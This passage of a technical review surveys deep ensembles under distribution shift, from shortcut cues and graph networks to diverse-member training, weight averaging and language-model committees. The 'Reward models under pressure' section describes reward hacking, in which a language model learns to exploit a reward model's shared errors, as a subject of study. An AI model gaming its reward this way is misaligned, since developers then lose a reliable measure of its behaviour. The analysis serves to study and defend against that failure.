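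One shape network alongside two background networks would not change the vote, but its disagreement with them would give a warning by rising from 14% on familiar photographs (0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9) to 50% on those with random backgrounds. *Shifts* (2021), which introduced a collection of data sets with real distribution shifts, favours ensembles partly on the expectation that members will pick up different misleading cues, whose effects then partly cancel.

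Random starts do not always produce such differences. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) tested this on artificial data. In one data set, several features were equally simple, with the two categories alternating in five bands along each. Networks with different random starts relied on different features, and their ensemble was more accurate than its members. In a second data set, one noisy feature separated the categories with a single cut, and the others were more complex. Every network relied on the simple, noisy feature and misclassified the same examples, so combining them brought no improvement.

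Networks trained on real photographs also tend to use only a small part of the available information. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) found this for small networks on two photograph collections, including one of land birds and water birds.

In *Anatomy of a Failure*, Oh, Kwark and colleagues (2026) trained networks to find prostate tumours in infrared images, which record the chemical make-up of tissue at ten wavelengths. The networks were right on 76.4% of test images, compared with 83.9% for networks that used ordinary stained slides of the same tissue. Replacing each infrared image with its average colour, which removed all shapes, changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Average colour is a valid cue, but it misses small tumours. Oh and colleagues did not test an ordinary deep ensemble. A network with five output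 heads, trained to make the heads rely on different features, raised accuracy by 3.2 points, less than half of the gap between infrared images and stained slides.

How much an ensemble helps can depend on how hard the misleading cue is to learn. In a bachelor's thesis, *When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Hidayat (2026) placed handwritten digits on photographs, gave each digit its own set of backgrounds, and swapped the sets between digits for testing. With four backgrounds per digit, accuracy was 37.5% for one network and 42.1% for an ensemble of eight. With eight backgrounds, which are harder to memorise, it was 71.3% for one network and 88.4% for the ensemble. These networks were trained to minimise squared error. With the loss more commonly used for classification, Hidayat's figures for eight backgrounds imply an accuracy of about 38% for one network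 and 37% for the ensemble.

An operator cannot tell from the level of agreement alone whether an ensemble's members have learned a shortcut. In *Trust Me, I Know the Way* (2025), ensembles trained on digit images with a shortcut disagreed more than ensembles trained without one. In one setting, however, the members agreed more as training went on.

An ensemble's accuracy also depends on whether a cue disappears or reverses. *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift* (2022) analyses an ensemble of two models, one that uses a misleading cue and one that does not. If the cue is missing, as in a photograph of a camel against a white wall, the first model has little evidence either way, so the second determines the result and the ensemble is about as accurate as the better model. If the cue points the wrong way, as when the camel stands on grass, the first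 model is wrong with high confidence, and the ensemble's accuracy falls between those of the two models.

### Networks that hardly disagree

Some ensembles give little warning even without an identifiable shortcut, because their members have become almost interchangeable. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy, 2026) studies graph neural networks, which work on data made up of linked items, such as atoms in a molecule or points on a road network. These networks compute the prediction for each item partly from information from neighbouring items.

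Vieira and colleagues tested ensembles of five models on eight data sets. In one of them, PEMS, the task is to predict traffic speeds at points on a road network where the model has no measurement. The table includes a constant guess, a single bell curve fitted to the training speeds and used for every point.

| Method | Negative log-likelihood | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Constant guess | 1.37 | 16.4 |
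| Single graph network | 2.51 | 13.5 |
| Ensemble of five | 2.39 | 13.6 |
| Bayesian graph network | 1.32 | 13.4 |
| Graph Gaussian process | 0.98 | 11.1 |

The ensemble predicted speeds more accurately than the constant guess, but it was so overconfident that its probabilities were worse. On average, the constant guess gave the true speed 2.8 times as much probability density as the ensemble did (e^(2.39 − 1.37)). The Gaussian process, whose uncertainty grows with distance from the measured points, did best. It suits this data set because speeds vary smoothly along roads and there is no other information about each point.

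PEMS was the worst case. On the other data sets, the ensembles generally beat the constant guess but improved little on a single network. For classification, they raised the probability given to the true answers by less than 1% compared with a single network. For numerical predictions, the gain was typically about 5% and at most about 14%. In earlier work on images, ensembles had gained roughly 20%.

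Most of the small gain came from slightly more accurate predictions, not better uncertainty estimates. When Vieira and colleagues combined the ensemble's average prediction with the variance from one randomly chosen member, the result was almost as good as the full ensemble on two of the three numerical data sets in this test, so the members' disagreement added almost nothing. On the third, Chameleon, the ensemble's negative log-likelihood improved, but its calibration error was nearly twice that of a single network (0.266 compared with 0.137).

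When Vieira and colleagues averaged the weights of several members into one network, it usually did worse than a single member. This suggests that the members had learned different weights that compute nearly the same function. In Fort and colleagues' earlier tests on photographs, by contrast, networks with unrelated weights gave different answers.

The disagreement among ensemble members did not return under shift. Vieira and colleagues trained on items with loosely connected neighbourhoods and tested on items with densely connected ones. On one data set, the share of variance the ensemble explained fell from 0.60 to 0.36. The ensemble's gain in probability over a single network stayed below 3%.

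### Why smooth predictions agree

Vieira and colleagues trace the agreement to the exchange of information between neighbours, which makes neighbouring predictions similar. Suppose there are three points in a row on a road. The measured speeds at the two ends are 50 and 70, and each member matches them exactly. A member that predicts b for the middle point has a total squared difference between neighbours of

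(b − 50)² + (70 − b)² = 200 + 2(b − 60)²

If this total averages at most 250 over the members, the average of (b − 60)² is at most 25, so the members' predictions for the middle point have a standard deviation of at most 5. If an accident has slowed traffic there to 20, the members will still predict about 60 and largely agree.

The general result for members that fit all the measured points exactly is

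total variance between members ≤ (ρ − E)/λ

Here ρ is a limit on the squared differences between neighbours, summed over all links and averaged over the members. E is the lowest such sum for any prediction that fits the measurements, and λ is small when some points are poorly connected to the measured ones. In the example, ρ = 250, E = 200 and λ = 2, which again gives 25. The formula limits how much members can disagree but not how wrong they can be.

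This account fits the relatively large gain on Chameleon, where linked items tend to differ, so a good model cannot make its predictions for them too similar. But it does not explain why the Bayesian version of the same kind of network did better on PEMS.

### Large models and a crash simulation

Disagreement can also shrink as networks grow. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, observed this in simple networks and in large image classifiers. He suggests that a large network may already behave like an average of many smaller ones. If each large network averages 100 small ones that vary independently, the variance between large networks is a hundredth of the variance between small ones. This is consistent with Dern and colleagues' result that members' variance falls as they get wider. Kirsch also recovered some of the lost disagreement by splitting a large network into varied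 parts.

In *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates*, Chavare (2026) trained ten networks to imitate a slow simulation of a steel bumper beam hitting a barrier. Given the thickness of the beam's two parts, each network predicts how the beam deforms. For one point on the front, he drew a band of two standard deviations on either side of the ensemble's average prediction. The band should contain the point's simulated position about 95% of the time, but on five test crashes it did so only 42.2% of the time.

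| Test crash | Thickness of first part, mm | Share of time inside the band | Average width of the band, mm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.70 | 5% | 2.4 |
| 37 | 2.00 | 6% | 3.7 |
| 83 | 2.62 | 65% | 10.0 |
| 33 | 2.77 | 67% | 11.1 |
| 5 | 2.79 | 67% | 11.1 |

Nine of the ten networks agreed closely and shared the same bias. The tenth had trained badly, with an average error of 6.7% compared with about 2.5% for the others. It widened the band in the last three crashes, which improved the coverage. Chavare gives a range of 1.4 to 2.6 millimetres for the thickness of the first part, and those three crashes exceed it. The two crashes with almost no coverage lie inside the range, so the ensemble failed on them without any obvious shift.

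Monte Carlo dropout had a larger average error (4.5% compared with 2.9%), but its bands always contained the simulated position. They were nearly twice as wide on average, at 13.75 millimetres. The study covers only one point on one beam, and successive moments of a crash are not independent tests. Its ensemble band included only the spread between members. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues' method for numerical predictions adds each member's estimate of variance, which might have widened the band. The result is therefore evidence against using spread alone as an error bar, not against deep ensembles in general.

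### Boats that collect their own data

In all these tests, the data did not depend on the predictions, but a system that acts on its predictions can create its own distribution shift. In *Better Calibrated, Better Planned*, Casado-Pérez, Popović and colleagues (2026) simulated four robot boats mapping an oil spill. At each step, a model uses the boats' measurements to estimate the amount of oil everywhere, on a scale from 0 to 1, along with its own uncertainty. A planner then sends the boats where more measurements should help.

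The next table shows the error at places the boats had not visited, for a planner that looks several moves ahead. The evidential network is a single network trained to output its own uncertainty. The last row comes from a different set of simulated spills.

| Travel budget per boat | Deep ensemble of five | Monte Carlo dropout | Evidential network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.083 | 0.102 | 0.031 |
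| 100 | 0.097 | 0.086 | 0.024 |
| 150 | 0.122 | 0.081 | 0.023 |
| 300 | 0.135 | 0.067 | 0.020 |

More data made the ensemble's estimates worse, while its average uncertainty fell. The evidential network reached an error of 0.020 with the measurements the ensemble's fleet had collected, so the boats had not chosen bad places to measure. The ensemble traced the outline of the spill better as the budget grew, so a user who looked only at the outline would have seen steady improvement.

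The cause was where the boats took their measurements. The training examples came from random paths, on which typically 22% of the measured places had oil. In operation, planners that followed the neural networks' uncertainty sent the boats mostly to the spill, and 49% to 82% of the measured places had oil. Casado-Pérez and colleagues tested this explanation by laying each fleet's paths over a different simulated spill. The number of measurements stayed the same, but fewer fell on oil.

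For the fleet guided by the ensemble and the look-ahead planner, the share of measurements taken on oil fell from 56% to 41%. The ensemble's extra error relative to the evidential network fell from 0.116 to 0.064. With a planner that ignores uncertainty, neither figure changed much. One fleet did not fit this pattern.

These results come from simulation, and the evidential network is Casado-Pérez and colleagues' own method. The ensemble had been more accurate than Monte Carlo dropout on test data from random paths (an error of 0.084 compared with 0.100). A developer who chose between the two on those data would have picked the ensemble, which got worse in use.

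### Reward models under pressure

Language-model training produces a stronger version of the same feedback. Developers often train a reward model on people's judgements of answers, then adjust the language model to produce answers the reward model scores highly. The language model can learn to exploit the reward model's errors, which researchers call reward hacking. An ensemble of reward models makes reward hacking harder. The table shows three possible answers and their scores from three reward models.

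| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A good answer | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Exploits an error in model 1 | 10 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Exploits an error in all three | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

If developers use only model 1, the second answer wins. Averaging the scores removes its advantage, and the more conservative rule of taking the lowest score penalises it further. Neither rule helps against the third answer.

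Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested reward-model ensembles both for training a language model and for choosing the best of several answers. They first showed that a single reward model can be unreliable, because optimising a language model for one reward model did not improve its score from another trained on the same data. Ensembles reduced this problem and did better than individual reward models.

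Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately, meaning that each had its own initial training on a large body of text, generalised better than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning. This matches Zhou and colleagues' point that image networks fine-tuned from one starting point tend to stay close together. But separate pretraining did not stop reward hacking, because all the members still shared some error patterns.

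*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reviews related experiments. In one, conservative ways of combining scores substantially reduced the harm from over-optimising, particularly when some of the human judgements were wrong. Another found that the estimated epistemic uncertainty was only weakly related to the reward models' actual errors, and attributed this partly to all the members coming from the same language model.

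Pretraining each reward model separately takes a lot of compute, so researchers later looked for less compute-intensive ways to make the models differ. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes ensembles whose members share one large network and differ only in their final layer. In a comparison it cites, members with small trainable additions throughout the network (LoRA) resisted reward hacking better than members with only separate final layers.

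Ordinary testing can easily miss a shared error that will turn up in training. Suppose one in 10,000 of a language model's answers exploits an error that every reward model in an ensemble shares. A test of 1,000 random answers has a 90% chance of including no such answers. Training may score millions of answers and make the highest-scoring kinds more common, so an exploit that starts out rare can become the model's usual answer.

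### What an operator can infer from agreement

When an ensemble's members disagree, at least one of them is wrong, but they may agree because the evidence is strong, because they rely on the same shortcut, or because their method favours smooth predictions.

An operator has to check some unanimous answers against the truth to find out how far to trust them. If 299 randomly chosen unanimous answers are all correct, the operator can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such answers are wrong, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. This bound holds only for the source that supplied the 299 cases. The three background networks would be wrong on 5% of their unanimous answers for familiar photographs and on 50% for photographs with random backgrounds. The operator therefore has to repeat the check when the data change, including when the system's own actions change them.

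Disagreement among members can still help locate errors, even when its size is misleading. In the oil-spill simulations, the ensemble's uncertainty was generally highest where its errors were largest, although the amounts did not match. Someone could use it to choose where to measure next, but not to decide when the map was accurate enough.

Other checks do not depend on the members' agreement. On the road data, comparing the ensemble with a constant guess was enough to expose its overconfidence. With one planner for the simulated boats, the ensemble's error reached about 0.5 at places the boats had already measured, while the sensor noise was only 0.01. An operator could have discovered this failure even more simply, by comparing the map with the boats' readings.

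## Members made to differ on purpose, 2019 to 2026

If every member of an ensemble has learned the same misleading cue, adding more members trained in the same way will not help. Researchers have therefore tried to build members that rely on different cues by varying the network design, the form of each network's input, or the goal of training. Most methods that helped under distribution shift also used some information about the shift, such as damaged photographs or unlabelled images from a new hospital.

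### Different network designs

All members of a standard deep ensemble share one network design. In *Neural Ensemble Search for Uncertainty Estimation and Dataset Shift*, Zaidi, Zela and colleagues (2020) choose a mixture of designs automatically. They train several hundred networks with randomly chosen designs, each separately on the same training data. They then use held-out data to pick the members one at a time, as in the method of Caruana and colleagues from the section on stacking, but use each network at most once.

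A second version builds the pool by evolution. It repeatedly picks a parent from the networks that currently work best together, changes one detail of the parent's design, trains the new network and retires the oldest one.

To prepare for shift, Zaidi and colleagues make the final selection using artificially damaged photographs. The test photographs are damaged in other ways, so a developer needs to know roughly what kind of shift to expect but not its exact form. The table gives error rates on CIFAR-10 for ensembles of three.

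| Ensemble | Undamaged | Severity 3 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single design, trained three times | 7.2% | 27.1% | 46.3% |
| One design chosen on damaged photographs, trained three times | 7.8% | 28.3% | 37.1% |
| Three networks from the random pool | 7.7% | 22.0% | 32.5% |

At severity 5, the error fell by 13.8 points from the first row to the last, and 9.2 of those points came from using damaged photographs to choose a single design. At severity 3, choosing a design this way did not help, and only mixing designs reduced the error.

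Zaidi and colleagues' mixed ensemble did slightly worse than the best design on undamaged photographs but much better on damaged ones, so it was more robust than its accuracy on undamaged photographs would suggest. Abe and colleagues found no such advantage when they mixed designs, but they picked equally accurate members at random, whereas Zaidi and colleagues chose theirs by performance on damaged photographs. Some of the extra robustness therefore probably came from that selection.

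The gain was smaller on Tiny ImageNet, a harder collection with more categories, where ensembles of ten had an error of 70.2% at severity 5 with evolved designs and 70.5% with one design chosen on damaged photographs. The search also takes a lot of computation, since Zaidi and colleagues trained 400 networks to find ten for CIFAR-10. The Asymmetric Duos of 2025, which pair a large network with a small one of another design, mix designs with much less computation.

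### Different versions of the input

In *Robustness via Cross-Domain Ensembles*, Yeo, Kar and colleagues (2021) give each network a different version of the same photograph. One network receives the original, and the others receive, for example, greyscale, blurred, sharpened or edge-only versions. A change in brightness hardly affects the edges, and blurring removes much of the speckle that a noisy camera adds. Some networks may therefore still receive a usable input, whatever the damage to the photograph.

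In their main tests, each network predicts a number for every pixel, such as its distance from the camera. The network also estimates the uncertainty of each prediction, and the ensemble weights the prediction by one divided by the square of that uncertainty. If one network predicts 2 metres with an uncertainty of 0.1 and another predicts 3 metres with an uncertainty of 0.5, the weights are 100 and 4, and the combined prediction is (100 × 2 + 4 × 3)/104 = 2.04 metres.

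This works only if a network's uncertainty rises when its prediction gets worse, which often did not happen on badly damaged images. Yeo and colleagues therefore trained each network further on noisy and blurred images, so that its estimated uncertainty matched its error while its predictions stayed nearly the same. On 11 other kinds of damage, the resulting ensemble had lower errors than a deep ensemble with the same number of members.

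They also tested the idea on ImageNet classification, using a plain average of eight networks and no extra training on damaged images. The error on undamaged photographs was 21.6%, compared with 21.5% for a deep ensemble of eight. Performance on damaged photographs was measured with the standard summary score, which expresses errors relative to those of AlexNet, an early network. The score was 67.9 for the ensemble with varied inputs, 70.4 for the deep ensemble and 76.2 for a single network. The two ensembles were therefore almost equally accurate on undamaged photographs but differed on damaged ones, although the gap between them was less than half the gap between the deep ensemble and the single network.

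This version needs no examples of the shift, but the designer must choose filters that preserve useful information when the shift occurs. Yeo and colleagues found that the results did not depend much on which filters they used. All the filtered images still come from the same photograph, so if mud on the lens hides a pedestrian, no filter can recover the pedestrian.

### Disagreement on unlabelled data

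In the earlier example of cows on grass and camels on sand, a network can fit the labels almost as well by using the background as by using the animal's shape. These two rules give different answers for cows on sand, so photographs of them would tell the rules apart even without labels. Two methods published in 2022 use unlabelled data in this way.

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree: Diversity through Disagreement for Better Transferability*, call their method D-BAT. (Wang and Wang's paper of 2025 has the same main title but a different subject.) It has three steps:

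1. Train one network in the usual way.
2. Train a second network to fit the same labelled data and, at the same time, to disagree with the first on the unlabelled data.
3. Average the two networks' probabilities, or pick the better network if labelled examples are available for comparison.

For two categories, the penalty for agreeing on an unlabelled input is −log(p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities the two networks give to the first category. The expression inside the logarithm is the chance that the networks' answers would differ if each were drawn independently using these probabilities. If both networks give "cow" 90%, that chance is 0.18 and the penalty is 1.71. If the second network gives "cow" 10% instead, the chance is 0.82 and the penalty is 0.20.

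*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) presents DivDis, a method that uses a single network with two or more output heads. Every head has to fit the labelled data, while training pushes their answers on the unlabelled data towards statistical independence. It does this by penalising mutual information, which measures how much one head's answer reveals about another's. Rewarding disagreement would not be enough, because a head that always gives the opposite answer to another relies on exactly the same features. With two equally common categories, mutual information is ln 2 ≈ 0.69 if two heads always agree or always differ, and zero if their answers are unrelated. A further penalty stops a head from giving the same answer to every input.

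A person then labels a few inputs, usually 16, on which the DivDis heads disagree most, and DivDis keeps the head that gets the most of them right. The final system is therefore one model chosen from a varied set, not an ensemble that combines its members' answers.

Lee and colleagues tested ensembles on a version of a bird-recognition task in which every training photograph showed waterbirds against water and landbirds against land. They compared accuracy on the combination of bird and background with the worst results. An ordinary ensemble of two models scored 34.8%. Using labels to pick the better model raised this only to 36.0%, because neither had learned to recognise the birds well. DivDis, which trains its members to differ, scored 82.4%.

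D-BAT's results show how much the choice of unlabelled data matters. Two of the tests in the next table use images that join a handwritten digit to a second picture. Both halves indicate the right answer during training, but the digit is random at test time. The third uses the tissue images from Miller and colleagues' study. The D-BAT figures are for the better of two networks.

| Test | Ordinary network | D-BAT, unlabelled data from the test source | D-BAT, unlabelled data from another source |
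|---|---|---|---|
| Digit joined to a coat or dress | 52.9% | 94.8% | 89.0% |
| Digit joined to a car or truck | 50.0% | 73.3% | 58.0% |
| Tumours in tissue from a new hospital | 80.3% | 93.1% | 88.8% |

On the tissue images, an ordinary ensemble of two networks was right 80.9% of the time, hardly better than a single network. An ensemble of two D-BAT networks reached 91.9% using unlabelled images from the test hospital. It reached 85.9% when the unlabelled images came from a different hospital, so part of the gain remained without images from the test hospital. On photographs of household objects in different styles, D-BAT improved an ensemble's accuracy by less than one percentage point.

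Pagliardini and colleagues prove, for a simple case with two equally good cues, that the second network will learn the cue the first one ignores. The proof requires unlabelled data in which the cues occur in new combinations. If the unlabelled photographs also differ for an irrelevant reason, such as a border added by another camera, the second network can meet the requirement to disagree without learning anything about shape. It can use the border to identify the unlabelled photographs and reverse its answers only on those.

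Training members to disagree on unlabelled data can also make an ensemble less confident about unfamiliar inputs. Pagliardini and colleagues trained four-member ensembles on five of the CIFAR-10 categories, used the other five as unlabelled data, and tested the ensembles on photographs from a separate collection. Deep ensembles classified many of these photographs with more than 90% confidence, while most of D-BAT's predictions had less than 70%. D-BAT's accuracy on the familiar categories was 91.2%, compared with 92% for the deep ensemble.

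Both methods address a shift that a developer has already sampled, at least approximately. Even then, neither is reliably better than the alternatives. DivDis classified 90.4% of tissue images correctly, compared with 86.7% for the best competing method that used unlabelled data. But on a data set of celebrity portraits, its accuracy for the worst-served group was 55.0%, while another method reached 81.1% when its developers could use group labels to adjust its settings. A related approach from 2026, the five-headed network that Oh and colleagues trained on infrared tumour images, also produced a modest gain.

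### Why rewarding disagreement can fail

DivDis and D-BAT reward disagreement only on unlabelled data. A developer could instead reward it on the training examples. Training the members together to minimise the loss of their average does this automatically, because that loss equals the members' mean loss minus their spread. This joint training works badly, though it seems natural because the user will see the average.

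*Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* (Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues, 2023) compared joint with separate training for eight network designs on ImageNet. Separate training was more accurate every time, by 4.2 to 13.6 percentage points. Five ResNet-18 networks, for example, reached 68.1% accuracy when trained separately and 62.7% when trained jointly.

Suppose the true temperature is 10 degrees and two members both predict 10. If one shifts its prediction to 5 and the other to 15, their average is still 10. The members' mean squared error and their spread have both risen from 0 to 25, so the loss of the average has not changed, and joint training does nothing to prevent the drift. More generally, a developer can minimise

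members' mean loss − β × spread

where β = 0 means separate training and β = 1 joint training. In the example, this equals 25 − 25β after the drift. At β = 0.5 the drift costs 12.5, at β = 1 it costs nothing, and at β = 1.1 the members gain 2.5 from it and would gain more by moving further apart.

Jeffares and colleagues call this effect learner collusion and looked for it on four tables of numerical data. When members were trained jointly, the spread of their predictions on test data was often much larger than the ensemble's squared error. Subtracting a constant from each member's predictions, without changing the average, typically removed about half of the spread, so much of it came from some members always predicting too high and others too low. Leaving out a few members at random also increased the error far more than it did after separate training, because the remaining members' errors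 no longer cancelled.

When members depend on one another in this way, the whole system can fail if one member does. The spread of their predictions is also no use as a warning, because it can be large where the average is exactly right. These problems mostly appeared when β was close to 1, and Jeffares and colleagues suggest that a weaker reward may still be worth exploring.

For classifiers, even a weaker reward can do harm. *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* reports that rewarding disagreement improved 73% of 86 ensembles of small networks but worsened 61% of 134 ensembles of large ones. On ImageNet, an ensemble of three ResNet-18 networks was right 71.5% of the time with ordinary training, 71.1% with a moderate reward and 70.2% with a strong one. Accuracy on newly collected CIFAR-10 photographs followed the same pattern, so the reward did not improve robustness in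 exchange for the lost accuracy.

The extra disagreement was mostly about photographs that an ordinary ensemble already classified correctly. Confident members can differ on these only if some of them get worse. Small networks are more often wrong or unsure, so they have more to gain from differing. Large networks that predict numbers can also benefit, because a prediction that is too high can offset one that is too low.

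### Averaging weights instead of outputs

Averaging the members' weights would produce a single network to run instead of several, but this usually fails when the networks were trained separately. One network may use its first unit to detect ears and its second to detect horns, while another does the reverse. Averaging their weights mixes the two detectors, and the resulting network is typically no better than an untrained one.

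Averaging networks can work if they share part of their training. In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021), Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues used CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions from the web. CLIP can classify photographs without further training by comparing each one with captions such as "a photo of a dog". Fine-tuning it on ImageNet makes it more accurate on ImageNet but can make it less accurate elsewhere. In one case, retraining only the last layer raised ImageNet accuracy from 76.2% to 85.4% but lowered average accuracy on five shifted versions of ImageNet, including sketches and sculptures, from 73.3% to 71.8%.

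Their method, WiSE-FT, keeps both sets of weights and averages them:

new weights = (1 − α) × original weights + α × fine-tuned weights

The WiSE-FT paper recommends α = 0.5 for users who know nothing about the shift, because that value was close to the best in most experiments. Compared with earlier methods, WiSE-FT raised accuracy by 4 to 6 percentage points on the five shifted versions of ImageNet and by 1.6 points on ImageNet itself. On six further shifts, such as satellite images of other regions, it beat the fine-tuned network by 1.7 to 23.2 points and lost at most 0.3 points on the original task.

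If fine-tuning changes only the last layer, averaging weights gives exactly the same scores as averaging outputs. If it changes every layer, averaging weights is not guaranteed to give a sensible result, but Wortsman and colleagues found that accuracy stayed high along the whole line between the two sets of weights. They link this to earlier observations of networks that share a starting point, and note that nobody fully understands why it happens.

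*Model Soups* (2022), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, averages the weights of several networks fine-tuned from one starting point with different settings. This improved accuracy without making the model slower to run. The method also makes use of networks that a developer has already trained while searching for good settings.

*Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) applies WiSE-FT to language models that learn to solve mathematics problems from worked solutions. As this training continues, a model's first answer is more often right, but its repeated attempts become more alike. Averaging weights from early and late in training kept the late model's accuracy and recovered some of the early model's variety. On a set of competition problems, the averaged model was more likely to get at least one of several attempts right. It also reached higher accuracy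 with less data when trained further with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. These experiments concern variety among one model's answers and do not test reliability on shifted data.

### How different misleading cues dilute one another

In *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization*, Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023) found that WiSE-FT's averaged network correctly classified a substantial number of photographs from the five shifted versions of ImageNet that both the original and the fine-tuned network got wrong. They explain this with an example of averaging outputs. In the training photographs, dogs are black and stand on floors, cows are spotted and stand on grass, and camels are brown and stand on sand. The test photograph shows a brown dog on grass.

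| | Dog | Cow | Camel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member that uses shape and background | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Member that uses shape and fur | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Each member gives a wrong answer, but they make different mistakes. Combining the members adds together their evidence from the animal's shape, while the misleading evidence remains split between two wrong answers.

Suppose that after the shift, the background and the fur each point to one of the three animals at random. With the scores in the table, each member is right only when its cue points to the right animal, which happens a third of the time. The average is wrong only when both cues point to the same wrong animal, which has probability 2/9, so it is right 78% of the time. If both members use the background, the average is right only a third of the time. With only two categories, averaging could not correct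 an input that both members get wrong, because both would favor the same wrong category.

Many researchers have tried to make networks ignore misleading cues, with limited success on real data. Lin and colleagues conclude that it can be easier to use many such cues, so that none has much influence. This also explains why an ensemble can fail completely when one cue dominates, as happened with the three background networks in the previous section.

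The dilution also requires members with similar confidence. If the member that uses fur has scores three times as large (1.2, 0 and 1.8), the averages are 0.8 for dog, 0.3 for cow and 0.9 for camel, so the ensemble is wrong again. Lin and colleagues found that fine-tuned CLIP was highly overconfident on shifted photographs, while the original was well calibrated. Fine-tuning with methods that discourage overconfidence improved WiSE-FT by an average of about 1.9 percentage points across the five shifted versions.

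Abe and colleagues found that ensembles have no effective robustness, but the members of their ensembles had all learned from the same photographs, so they probably shared most of their misleading cues. WiSE-FT starts from a network that already has high effective robustness, because its training data were far more varied, and combines it with one that is more accurate on the original task. The average did better under shift than either network, beating the original CLIP by 1 to 9 points. Both results agree with Taori and colleagues' conclusion that robustness comes mainly from more varied data. Averaging helped preserve that robustness during fine-tuning, so a developer without a robust network to start from cannot expect the same gain.

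### Inputs chosen to cause errors

Members that rarely fail together on ordinary inputs may still fail together on inputs that an attacker has searched for. The attacker only has to change the ensemble's final answer, which does not require fooling every member.

Pang, Xu and colleagues proposed a defence in 2019 that trains the members jointly and rewards them for spreading their remaining probability over different wrong categories. They intended that an altered image that pushed one member towards "cat" would push another towards something else. In their own tests, these ensembles resisted attacks better than ordinary ones. In 2020, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues re-examined 13 published defences, including this one, and circumvented all of them with attacks designed for each.

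Fort and Lakshminarayanan's *Ensemble Everything Everywhere* (2024) builds an ensemble inside one network. The network takes in each image at several resolutions at once and combines predictions from several of its layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported high accuracy under a standard set of attacks without adversarial training, the usual defence, in which a network learns from altered images. Later that year, a group that included Carlini and Tramèr found that the design had made the standard attacks ineffective without making the network robust, and that stronger attacks removed most of the reported accuracy.

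Yeo and colleagues also tested their varied inputs against one family of attacks. The table gives the average error when the networks predict which way each visible surface faces.

| Method | Weak attack | Strong attack |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.082 | 0.144 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.075 | 0.157 |
| Varied inputs | 0.076 | 0.128 |
| Single network with adversarial training | 0.058 | 0.055 |

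Under the strong attack, the deep ensemble did worse than a single network. Varied inputs helped somewhat, but the error was still more than twice that of the network with adversarial training. That network had trained on the same attacks used in the test, so its figures show what is achievable when the defender knows the attack in advance. The defence with varied inputs had no such training, but after what happened to the other two defences, a developer should not rely on its advantage until an independent group has tried to break it.

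## Committees of language models, 2022 to 2026

A developer can assemble an ensemble of language models, often called a committee, without training any of them. The developer sends one question to several commercial models, or several times to the same model, and combines the answers. Errors might coincide less often among models from different companies than among networks trained on one data set.

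### Three ways to combine answers

A language model builds its answer from tokens, which are words or parts of words, and usually picks each token at random according to the probabilities it has computed. Two runs on the same question can therefore end in different answers. Self-consistency, which Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses this variation by having the model work through a problem several times and taking the most common final answer as the output.

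A majority vote over a model's repeated attempts removes occasional slips, but it cannot correct a mistake that the model makes most of the time. For example, a model might be right in 70% of its attempts on 80% of questions. On the other 20%, a misconception might lead it to the same wrong answer in 70% of its attempts.

| Questions | One attempt | Vote of five | Vote of very many |
|---|---|---|---|
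| Occasional slips (80% of questions) | 70% | 84% | 100% |
| Misconception (20% of questions) | 30% | 16% | 0% |
| All | 62% | 70% | 80% |

A vote across different models can also remove a misconception, as long as the right answer still gets more votes than any wrong one.

In Mixture-of-Agents, which Junlin Wang and colleagues proposed in 2024, several models answer a question, then each model in a second layer reads all the answers and writes a new one. After one or more such rounds, a final model writes the output. Unlike a vote, this can produce a right answer that no model gave at first, for example by joining the sound first half of one proof to the sound second half of another. But a persuasive wrong answer can mislead a model that had the right one.

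Weak members can also make a committee worse. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) cites a later finding that fusing repeated answers from the best single model often works better than fusing answers from a mixture of models. In that account, mixing helps only when the models are similar in quality.

### How often models share a wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards, Stanford's HELM (71 models, 14,042 questions) and Hugging Face's (349 models, 12,032 questions). Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are right, so Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often they picked the same wrong option.

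When two models both answered a Helm question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time. Each question has three wrong options, so choosing among them at random would produce a match 33% of the time. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, the models matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance.

Some of the models' agreement on wrong answers may come from the questions. If one wrong option attracts 70% of wrong answers, another 20% and the third 10%, two models that err independently will still pick the same wrong option in 54% of the cases where both are wrong (0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01). In Eckhardt and Lee's analysis, hard inputs similarly made separately written programs fail together, and such shared errors weaken a vote whatever their cause.

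Pairs of models from the same company agreed more often, by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face. On Helm, accuracy had a larger effect than sharing a company. Kim and colleagues' regression predicts 74% agreement, instead of 60%, when both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average. More accurate models make fewer mistakes but are less able to correct one another's. The leaderboards include 2024 models such as Llama 3.1 and 3.2.

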